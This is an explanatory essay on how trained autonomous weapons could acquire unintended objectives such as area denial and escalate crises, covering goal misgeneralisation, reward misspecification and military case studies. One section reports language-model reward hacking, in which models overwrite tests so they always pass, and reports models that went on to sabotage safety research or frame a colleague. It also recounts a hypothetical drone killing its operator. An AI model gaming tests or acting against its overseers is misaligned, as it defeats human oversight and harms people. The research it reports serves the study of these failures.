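# Emergent goals and area denial in autonomous weapons: how unintended objectives could escalate a crisis

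## Autonomous weapons, area denial and escalation

Once activated, autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have for decades used simple ones that follow rules written by engineers, but some newer ones act on behaviour learned from data or simulated experience. One worry is that a learned weapon could acquire an objective in training that nobody gave it, such as keeping every vessel out of a stretch of sea. Its owners might notice the odd behaviour but be unable to explain it. A hostile government already in a crisis with them could see armed machines closing off the water, take this for a deliberate move and respond in kind. That would escalate the crisis and, in the worst case, draw in nuclear forces.

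In a hypothetical example, two hostile states face each other across a narrow strait. One sends merchant ships through in convoy and guards them with armed sea drones, small crewless boats whose behaviour its engineers trained in simulation. After a few days, the drones start acting in ways no commander ordered. They drift away from the convoy, spread out, and begin chasing off anything that enters the strait, and then firing on it, even when there is no convoy to guard.

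### What makes a weapon autonomous

The most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It describes a system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the full definition, which also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can act without further input. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that governments have not agreed on an international definition, and that the US one depends mainly on the operator's role and much less on how sophisticated the technology is.

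Such a definition can put very old and very new machines in the same class. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) report the complaint that it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

Academics more often talk about where the human sits in a decision-making "loop". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, a human in the loop means that people select and engage the targets. With a human on the loop, the machine does both, but a supervisor can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised one. American policy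 does not require a human in the loop. The phrase never appears in the policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which was written before the 2023 revision. The policy calls for a demanding senior review of proposed autonomous weapons, with some exemptions.

A weapon's category can change with the circumstances. The Phalanx, an automatic gun on US Navy ships, is a last defence against incoming missiles, and a crew member who has to approve each shot may not have time to do so before the missile hits. Speed pushes people out of the loop in that case, and jamming can do the same. In the invented strait, an officer ashore watches the drones and can order them to stop, which puts a human on the loop. Once the other side jams the radio link, the human is out of the loop, even though the drones' software has not changed.

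### Written rules and learned behaviour

The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, is a loitering munition that flies over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use it as their example of older autonomous weapons, whose simple tracking functions make them predictable. An engineer can read the Harpy's targeting rule and say in advance what would set it off, although it may well hit the wrong radar.

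For a learned system, engineers write a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, usually the connection strengths in a neural network, until the results look good. No one writes the resulting rule directly, and people often can't read it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues name three properties that distinguish weapons using such systems: opacity (people struggle to interpret the decisions), adaptivity (behaviour shifts with new inputs) and drift (performance degrades after deployment). They also stress brittleness, a sharp loss of performance in conditions outside the training data. One of their examples is a targeting model trained in forest that misidentifies vehicles in desert.

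"Learned" covers at least two quite different things, and the difference matters a lot for the claim. In supervised learning, developers show a system many labelled examples, say pictures of tanks and pictures of tractors, until it labels new pictures well. The product is a recogniser. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, and its product is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The system observes its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward and tries again, often millions of times in simulation. The algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Formally, and leaving out refinements, it searches for the policy π that maximises the expected total reward over a run of T steps:

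E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], with actions chosen by π.

Only the rewards r appear in that expression, so the designers' intentions affect it only through the rewards they wrote and the situations they simulated. The reward may differ from what they wanted (reward misspecification), or the system may keep its skills in new conditions but use them for a different objective (goal misgeneralisation).

An emergent goal here means an objective that a system's behaviour consistently serves although no designer or commander specified it. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the machine has wishes or awareness. An emergent goal also differs from an ordinary error, such as a recogniser labelling a ferry as a warship, which is a mistake about one ship. The invented drones recognise ships correctly and manoeuvre and cooperate competently, but they do so in service of an objective nobody gave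 them, which would look like a plan to an outside observer.

### Choosing a method and choosing a goal

In September 2022, Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, told reporters that American systems would devise courses of action for a task a human had assigned, and choose among them. Work said the United States was avoiding machines that could set their own goals. Work also conceded that a weapon's ability to set its own objectives would be central to military competition, and that authoritarian governments might hand more decisions to machines, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*, which reported the remarks. Work most feared systems that could order a pre-emptive or retaliatory strike by themselves.

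The distinction is useful, but it concerns what designers set out to build. An emergent goal can arise in a system that wasn't designed to choose its own goals. The engineers in the invented case would truthfully say that they gave the drones one task and left them only the choice of means. But if training went wrong, the policy would serve a different objective from the start, without a machine ever choosing it.

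A second difficulty is that broad tasks make it hard to tell a method from a new goal. "Protect the convoy" could justify escorting the ships closely, warning other vessels away, or emptying the strait a day ahead. One test is what the drones do when the task no longer calls for an empty strait. If they clear the water only while ships are due, they have found a drastic method, but if they continue after the last convoy has gone, the label "emergent goal" begins to fit. A badly written stop condition would produce the same behaviour, however.

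People also use "emergent" to describe surprising methods. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) applies the word to learning systems that achieve their goals by exploiting opportunities their designers did not foresee. The methods of such systems are unpredictable, but their goals do not change. Unpredictable methods can be dangerous in a weapon, but claiming that a system can find them is weaker than claiming that it can develop new goals.

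### Area denial and escalation

Area denial means stopping others from entering or using an area, by threat or by attack, without necessarily occupying it. Military planners usually speak of "anti-access/area denial", or A2/AD. Anti-access measures keep an opponent's forces from reaching a region, and area denial restricts what they can do once they are in or near it. Anti-ship cruise missiles are a standard example. States deny areas on purpose and spend heavily on doing so, so a navy that finds a strait closed to it has an obvious explanation other than a malfunction.

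Escalation is the intensifying or widening of a conflict. The American strategist Herman Kahn described it as a ladder. The Forge's *Autonomous and Automated Weapon Systems* reproduces a version in which "subcrisis disagreement" is the bottom rung, a show of force is the fourth, acts of violence are the sixth and an intense crisis is the eighth. Later writers called movement up the ladder "vertical escalation" and the spread of a conflict by indirect means, such as proxy wars, "horizontal escalation". The hypothetical drones would go from a show of force to acts of violence without anyone deciding to escalate.

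This literature often discusses two kinds of unintended escalation. Accidental escalation results from an event that nobody in authority intended, such as the drones' first shots. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but doesn't know that it is crossing a line that matters to the other. Suppose the drones' owner, still unaware of the fault, deliberately sends more of them into the strait to reinforce an escort, and they enter waters that the other state's missile submarines use. The other state sees a threat to its second-strike force, the nuclear weapons it counts on to survive an attack and retaliate. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that autonomous systems in conventional operations could raise the risk of both kinds of escalation, with consequences for nuclear stability. The argument rests on reasoning about possible futures rather than a count of incidents.

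Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Strategic stability is broader and means that nuclear-armed rivals feel no pressure to start or escalate a war. Much of the argument about AI and strategic stability concerns automating the nuclear response. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports that a few optimists think an automated system might preserve deterrence because hypersonic and stealthy weapons leave so little time to respond, while pessimists consider such a system highly dangerous. The claim about emergent goals is that a conventional weapon could start the escalation, even if humans make every nuclear decision.

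### Two early statements of the worry

Two works from 2018 and 2019 helped connect weapons that use machine learning with accidental conflict, but each differs slightly from the claim above.

Eckersley (2018) wrote *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* for defence planners in the months after Google staff had campaigned against their company's work for the US military drone programme. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, published the paper. The paper lists four dangers, the first two being that adversaries can fool machine-learning systems and can hack them. The third is that reinforcement learning is unpredictable. Trained agents tend to follow the literal mathematical form of their objective, and they can behave badly in conditions not covered in training. Eckersley concluded that militaries should not deploy such agents until major breakthroughs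 had made them robust.

The fourth danger is "the possibility of conflicts starting by accident" as autonomous systems react to one another. Eckersley argues by analogy with stock-market crashes and internet outages in which complex automated systems failed together. The EFF paper also notes that the analogy is limited, because markets and networks generally recover, while a cascade of automated fire might not be recoverable.

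Eckersley's third and fourth dangers together come close to the claim, but he doesn't quite combine them. In the paper, the accidental war starts because of the number and complexity of the interacting systems, and machine learning makes the danger worse because its behaviour is hard to reason about. Eckersley doesn't describe a weapon with a stable objective of its own, and he never mentions area denial. The paper's account of AI capability also reflects when it was written, with Go and the early Dota 2 matches as the high points of reinforcement learning.

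Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, shifted the concern from weapons to the computer systems around nuclear forces. They argue that nuclear deterrence requires that authorised people can always detect an attack and launch a response, and that unauthorised people can never launch. Machine learning threatens this in two ways. Its use inside nuclear command, communications and surveillance systems creates new points of attack, partly because developers cannot scrutinise learned behaviour as closely as written rules. Its use by attackers makes cyber operations and influence campaigns cheaper and harder to trace. Both of their scenarios concern attackers' use of machine learning. In one, a state searches for weaknesses in another's nuclear computer systems, and in the other, it manipulates the opinions of the other state's officials,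 recruits and public.

A human adversary drives both scenarios. Neither involves a machine acquiring an objective, and neither uses area denial as an example. Avin and Amadae acknowledge that the path from a compromised peripheral system to an unauthorised launch is not always easy to chart, and they say that the threats amplify old ones. But they do describe a mechanism for inadvertent escalation. Some satellites and intelligence systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attacker may think it is hitting a conventional target while the victim sees an attack on its nuclear capability. This mechanism doesn't require a cyberattack, so in principle a misbehaving drone could trigger it too.

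Their chapter appeared in a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that is less alarmed overall. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin (2019) presents the contributors as broadly agreeing that "Terminator-like" machines and super-intelligent systems that resist control are the wrong thing for policymakers to worry about. They saw the main danger as militaries overlooking how brittle, opaque and easily spoofed the technology is. AI has become far more capable since May 2019, so the dismissal of systems that resist control needs fresh support. The concern about brittleness and opacity has held up better, and is still central to the case that Simmons-Edler and colleagues made in 2025. In their escalation scenario, an autonomous weapon on border patrol mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. The consequences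 are close to those in the invented strait, but the cause is a misreading of a single event, which is simpler than an emergent goal and probably more likely.

### Weapons in use in late 2026

By the end of 2026, there were two widely reported cases from the war in Ukraine in which drones killed people with no human making the final choice of target.

The earlier case took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and became public only in June 2026, when Matthew Sparkes reported it in *New Scientist*. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they met, and two Russian soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?*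 (2026), which describes the test as a one-off. The drones cut their communications link and used onboard AI to search for targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", meaning everything inside the area the operators had picked.

That remark describes something very like area denial by machine. But people selected the area and instructed the drones to attack whatever was in it, and the drones did so, so the test is not evidence for emergent goals. It does show that at least one developer has built the outward behaviour that an emergent goal would supposedly produce. An adversary who encountered that behaviour could therefore reasonably assume that somebody had ordered it.

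There is more physical evidence for the other case. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. *The New York Times* investigated with Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic specialists, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its findings. The roughly six Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting. Inside, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer from the fatal drone was unencrypted, so experts could examine the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course and code showing which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

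On this account, an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, and near the end of the flight the drone selects its final target by itself, in this case propane tanks. The Insider reports that the drone exploded before reaching them because it failed to get round a building near the station. The investigators describe a target-recognition system joined to a navigation system. None of the accounts mentions reinforcement learning, and they report a steering failure, whereas a drone with an emergent goal would use its skills competently to pursue the wrong target.

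Such weapons were still the exception. Meduza says that, until then, both armies had used machine vision at scale only in the last stage of an attack, to stay on a target that an operator had already picked. Russia had been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, according to Ukraine, and Ukraine was testing AI target selection in Crimea. But the hardware is spreading. UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence has also found Nvidia Jetson computers in Russia's long-range Geran-2 attack drones, and believes they may allow target recognition and terminal guidance.

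All of these are one-way weapons. A Molniya destroys itself when it hits its target, so it has little opportunity to hold an area or show an objective that persists from one day to the next. The invented sea drones would need a learned policy that governs both movement and fire, on a platform that stays out for days. Platforms for such a weapon exist. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list several crewless vessels in their survey of publicly documented systems up to 2024, including an American fleet of surface vessels already deployed and a Chinese patrol ship at the demonstration stage. The survey does not show that any of them carries weapons controlled by a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

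## How training can give a weapon an objective nobody chose

A weapon trained by reinforcement learning can acquire an unintended objective through reward misspecification or goal misgeneralisation. Researchers have produced both faults, by accident or on purpose, mostly in games and coding tasks.

### From state to reward

In 2020 Lockheed Martin entered a computer pilot in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest of simulated air combat held by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the pilot's training in enough detail to use it as a worked example.

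Fifty times per simulated second, the program reads the state, a list of numbers giving the position, speed, orientation and health of both aircraft. Its policy converts the state into an action, which consists of settings for the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. The simulator works out where both aircraft will be a fiftieth of a second later and gives a reward. This repeats until one aircraft has lost or 300 seconds have passed. Meanwhile, the learning algorithm goes through records of earlier fights and adjusts the policy network. Lockheed's method, like many others, also trains a second network, the "critic", to estimate how much reward is still to come from a given state. The policy, or "actor", shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.

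Lockheed's method also discounts later rewards. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, the expected total that training maximises is then

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …].

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Lockheed set γ at 0.99, so at fifty steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 60% of its full value, and one five seconds away for about 8%. This setting trains the policy to favor rewards in the next few seconds over later ones, though few people would call it a choice of objective.

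After training, engineers normally freeze the policy and install it without the reward. At sea, such a weapon would keep doing whatever had earned reward in the simulator, and nothing on board would signal that this behavior no longer served its purpose.

### When the reward is wrong

As an example of reward misspecification, suppose the engineers of the invented sea drones award one point for every minute in which no other vessel comes within a kilometre of a merchant ship. Drones that stay close to the convoy sometimes let a fishing boat within that distance, and score perhaps 54 points an hour. Drones that chase every boat away in advance score 60. The score leaves out the harm to the fishermen and the anger of the neighbouring state, so training favours chasing boats away.

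The standard real example also involves boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's team trained to play the racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the team assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the course.

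Designers often add intermediate points like these because a reward for the final result alone comes too rarely to learn from. This is called reward shaping. Google DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to show that shaping can change which policy is best, unless the extra points are "potential-based". In that form, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s) that measures how near it is to success, and (ignoring discounting) rewards a move from s to s′ with Φ(s′) − Φ(s) points. A boat that circles back to its starting point then gets zero extra points for the lap, because the gains and losses cancel, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave points again on every lap.

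For a race, distance along the course is an obvious choice of Φ. It's much harder to find a number that measures progress towards protecting a convoy without provoking a neighbour. Potential-based shaping also doesn't change which policy is best under the underlying reward, so it can't repair a reward that omits something important.

In 2018, Eckersley showed defence planners the circling boat and an agent that played a Road Runner game. The agent had learned to kill its own character on the first level because it could collect more points there than on the second.

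### When the reward is right

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct. Suppose the reward R is exactly what the designers want, but another reward R′ would have produced the same scores in every training situation. Training then provides no basis for choosing between them. The policy may come to act as if R′ were its objective, and the difference appears only when conditions change.

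Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known one uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

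An agent that runs through a level will hit some coins by chance, so the raw success rate can mislead. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and found that the agent collected the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

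The fault was easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over only the last fifth of each level was enough to teach an agent to find coins anywhere. But the experimenters knew which feature to vary because they had created the ambiguity. An engineer simulating a strait would have to guess which of the simulation's many regularities the policy might come to depend on.

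Some proxies were also harder to train away. When Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in mazes with the cheese always in the top right corner, it learned to go to the corner. They then spread the cheese over a gradually larger region, which made the corner an unreliable guide, but the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

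In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good strategy. With twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather keys it could never use before opening the last chests. It seemed to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, even though collecting keys and earning reward had not coincided perfectly in training.

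Langosco and colleagues list two conditions that must hold for this to happen. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training but not later. They expect policies to pick up proxies that are simpler than the real objective or are rewarded more often. Both conditions are common, but neither guarantees the fault.

In the invented case, the engineers might have written an excellent reward, with heavy penalties for harming neutral ships, but included a convoy in every simulated run. Training would then never have distinguished guarding the convoy from controlling the water around it, which would explain why the drones carry on after the last convoy has gone. Monitoring the training score would not have helped, because the drones earned their high score by performing well in the simulations.

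### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

The game experiments are old and small. Newer evidence comes mostly from large language models trained on programming tasks, where an answer earns reward if it passes an automatic test. Passing the test without doing the task is called reward hacking.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that measures this gap exactly. A model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and it can edit both the problem file and the test file. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 only if the arithmetic is correct. A hack is any attempt with proxy reward 1 and true reward 0. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack.

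The researchers then trained models that had not hacked to imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. About 1.2% of those solutions were cheats, which remained because the researchers followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the test. After reinforcement learning, the worst model hacked in over 96% of cases by overwriting the test so that it always passed. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, hardly hacked after the same training. The hacking also appeared in coding tasks the models had not trained on. A weapon's developers might likewise begin with recorded human manoeuvres before moving to trial and error. In this experiment, a small share of bad examples was enough to change what trial and error produced.

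Reward hacking can also affect conduct unrelated to the original task. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints on how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then tested them in unrelated scenarios, including one where a model working as a trading assistant could frame a human colleague for a compliance violation, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs that never learned to.

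In their experiment, a sentence in the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable largely prevented the spread, but Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the same remedy in other models. Jose and Stastny also tried a less direct remedy, training the model before reinforcement learning on some 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as harmless and useful. Although the model came to speak well of hacking, even when challenged, it still ended up more misaligned after reinforcement learning than models trained without the documents. Its misalignment scores in individual runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

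I would be a mistake to carry all of this over to a sea drone.

The spread seems to depend on an association between cheating and bad conduct that language models learn from text. A policy trained from scratch on ship positions is not trained on text, so there is little reason to expect this particular effect in it. The risk would be higher in a weapon whose planning software included a language model.

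Developers' own reports suggest that faults in training environments are common. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training groups of AI agents on collective rewards, records 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments during a single run, although the team had audited the environments beforehand. Some environments leaked the answer, and others contained broken tasks with no problem statement. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives the example of a model that had to repair a piece of software and instead installed a later version to read the finished repair. Its developers responded with a "hack agent" that attacked the training environments until it could find no more exploits. Both teams found faults largely by watching capable models exploit them. A simulator of armed encounters at sea would need the same scrutiny, and its builders would find it harder to define the correct answer.

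### What "goal" means here

All these experiments identify a goal from the outside. Langosco and colleagues make this precise by comparing two explanations of a recorded path τ. On one, an agent seeking some reward produced it, and on the other, a "device" did, meaning a mechanism with no objective. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little of the intended reward in new conditions and, on average,

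p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

The researchers tried this in a small grid world. One policy reliably went to where its target used to be, and the method gave a probability above 0.999 that it was an agent. Another policy got stuck when its starting point moved, and the method gave it a probability of about 0.07. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, and the researchers say it does not naturally fit systems of several agents, which would include a group of drones.

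Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent's actor and critic had learned different things. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and whether the coin was there made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, a policy based on the critic's values would have stopped there, but the actor walked through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Anyone who looked inside the network for the agent's goal and took it from the critic's values would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

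Some researchers worry about a stronger possibility, "mesa-optimisation", in which a trained network itself searches for actions that serve an inner objective. The CoinRun researchers point out that their work does not show this, and goal misgeneralisation can happen without it. The claim about weapons doesn't depend on it either, because a navy facing the hypothetical drones has to deal with what they do, whether or not their networks run such a search.

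However, the inner workings do matter for prediction. The objectives "keep boats out of the strait" and "keep boats five kilometres from any drone" would produce the same behaviour as long as the drones stayed in the strait. If a current carried one of the drones out to sea, only the second objective would make it keep boats away there, which would surprise observers who had assumed the first.

### The head-on attacks of AlphaDogfight

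The nearest military case with a detailed public record is the AlphaDogfight contest, in which eight teams took part. In August 2020 the winning program, from the small firm Heron Systems, fought an experienced F-16 pilot who wore a virtual-reality headset, and won all five fights. DeMay, White and colleagues, whose laboratory at Johns Hopkins ran the contest for DARPA, attributed the program's success to aggressive and very accurate forward gun attacks (*AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022).

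According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), the program turned straight towards its opponent, fired, and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. American training rules normally keep human pilots at least 500 feet apart and forbid them to face off directly. The rules are meant to prevent accidents, but they also have a combat reason, since a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

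Lockheed's reward, which Pope and colleagues published, shows how such a tactic can arise. In the contest simulator, an aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was in a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second at distance d was (3000 − d)/2500, so it increased as the aircraft got closer. Lockheed trained one policy with a reward for staying behind the opponent's tail, the classic position of advantage. The designers removed that condition for two "shooter" policies, and both learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. Their reward penalized flying too low and entering the opponent's sights, but it had no specific penalty for a near-collision.

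The programs used a surprising method, but they did what the designers wanted, which was to shoot down the opponent. The reward was misspecified only if the intended objective was real air combat, in which the airframe and the training rules matter. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the programs also had perfect information about the state of the fight, which no real aircraft has. They warn in general terms that reward shaping is "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended".

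DARPA then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the earlier simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, and that the team added them before the live dogfights. This is a small, well-documented case of a military training setup that lacked something important, and the engineers caught it in time. Johns Hopkins APL built training rules and safety protocols into the test software. The Air Force's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft made 21 test flights, with nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet, and carried safety pilots who could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights. DARPA says that the AI broke none of the training rules,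 according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

More recent tests have given the software a larger role. In April 2026 it flew 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, using a live infrared sensor, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the AI locked on to the targets itself, which people had done in the earlier dogfights. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that a parallel experiment tested updated constraints meant to keep autonomous systems within limits set by their operators. The Aviationist (2026) describes Lockheed tests of missile evasion that included algorithms for checking whether an agent behaves in the air as it did in simulation.

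The flight tests are good evidence that engineers can keep a learned policy within rules they have thought of. A constraint on distance or structural load limits what the policy can do, whatever objective it has learned. But if nobody had written a rule about fishing boats, the drones in the invented strait might chase one off without breaking any constraint.

### The "rogue drone" of 2023

The most famous story of a weapon with its own goal is about a simulation that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator sometimes refused it permission to attack. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator and, when its trainers penalised that, destroyed the communications tower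 that carried the operator's orders.

News outlets around the world reported the story as a real simulation. In early June Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken, and that the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military that the Air Force had never run. He still considered the outcome plausible. The Air Force also denied that any such simulation had taken place.

The story is a coherent illustration of reward misspecification, because the reward counts missile sites and leaves out the operator. But it doesn't explain how the drone would have learned to attack the operator. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a system has tried, so the simulator would have needed to include an operator and a tower that the drone could attack, and to let the drone fire freely once they were destroyed. An ordinary simulator of attacks on missile sites would probably do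 neither.

### Weapons that pair a classifier with an autopilot

Sceptics can object that most weapons in use today are not built like these agents. Those weapons combine an image classifier, which labels what the camera sees, with a navigation program that engineers wrote by hand. Neither part has learned by trial and error to bring about a result, so the weapon has no learned objective that could go wrong.

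Pope and colleagues wrote that the autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems then in service were limited to rule-based methods because people did not trust AI-based ones. Kohler writes that the high risk had historically kept machine learning out of flight control. As far as anyone has reported, the Molniya drones from Zaporizhzhia, with their target recogniser and stored terrain images, fit the same pattern.

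But a classifier can also learn to rely on the wrong features. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralisation to image recognisers' reliance on features that happen to work in training. Suppose every hostile craft in a classifier's training pictures was small and fast, and the classifier learned to look for size and speed instead of weapons. A hand-written rule to attack whatever the classifier marks as hostile would then send the drones after every speedboat, day after day. On a purely behavioural definition, that comes close to an emergent goal, although it could equally be called a systematic recognition error. It would not make the drones leave their convoy or spread out across a strait, which would also require a learned movement policy.

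The objection may also weaken with time. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Hivemind, Shield AI's software for coordinating drone swarms, as already deployed. Shield AI was also one of DARPA's partners in the X-62A tests. They do not say whether the deployed version of Hivemind includes policies trained by reinforcement learning. The objection seems right for the weapons now doing most of the killing, but it is much less certain to hold for the next generation of crewless aircraft and boats.

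There is no well-documented public case of a fielded weapon acquiring, through training, an objective nobody gave it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues name 26 military systems with AI or crewless capabilities, and the technical failures they discuss are misidentified vehicles, faulty sensors and commanders who trust bad advice. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Armed forces keep much of their test data secret, and DARPA's programme manager would not disclose who won the first live dogfights. A drone that pursued the wrong objective and then crashed might also leave no evidence to distinguish it from one that had malfunctioned.

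## Why the unintended objective might be to keep others out of an area

The unintended objectives that researchers have documented, such as hoarding keys or running to the end of a level, have no obvious military counterpart. Even so, there are two arguments for expecting area denial from a faulty guard weapon. Letting one attacker through is far worse for a guard than turning away a harmless vessel, so training can favour a wide safety margin. The other argument, which is more general and much more disputed, is that controlling space helps with almost any objective.

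### How two penalties can close a strait

Suppose the engineers of the hypothetical sea drones score them with penalties instead of counting quiet minutes. The drones lose 100 points for each intrusion, when an unknown vessel gets within a kilometre of a merchant ship. To discourage needless violence, they also lose 5 points for each engagement, when a drone drives a vessel off by force. Assume for now that engagements always work and that the drones decide only once whether to engage each vessel.

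If a vessel has probability p of intruding, leaving it alone costs 100p points on average, and engaging it costs 5. Engaging is the better choice whenever

100p > 5, or p > 0.05.

So under the best policy, the drones engage any vessel whose chance of intruding exceeds 5%. Say the chance is 8% for an unknown vessel 10 km from the convoy and 3% for one at 15 km. Waiting loses 8 points on average at 10 km, so the drones engage, and 3 points at 15 km, so they hold off. If the chance falls steadily between those distances, the dividing line is at 13 km.

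The drones therefore clear the sea out to at least 10 km, though nobody ordered a zone that wide and the reward covers only the innermost kilometre. The cleared circle has at least a hundred times the area of the protected one. In a strait 20 km across, drones protecting a convoy in mid-channel would close the water from shore to shore. Of every 100 vessels they engaged at the 10 km mark, 92 would have done no harm.

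The width of the area depends on the ratio of the two penalties. Doubling the intrusion penalty lowers the threshold to 2.5% and pushes the line out past 15 km. Doubling the engagement penalty raises the threshold to 10% and brings the line inside 10 km. An engineer may choose these numbers to reflect how much the merchant ships matter, without realising that they also determine where the line falls.

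The calculation is too simple in at least two ways, and both make the zone look wider than it might be. First, real drones could wait to see which vessels keep approaching. Suppose 100 vessels come within 10 km and 30 of them carry on to 5 km, including all 8 that will intrude. Engaging all 100 early loses 500 points, while waiting and engaging the 30 loses 150. If late engagements fail at a rate f, waiting loses 150 + 800f points, so the wide zone scores better only when f is above about 44%. Late engagements could fail that often if attackers were fast and drones too few, but not if the boats were slow and drones plentiful.

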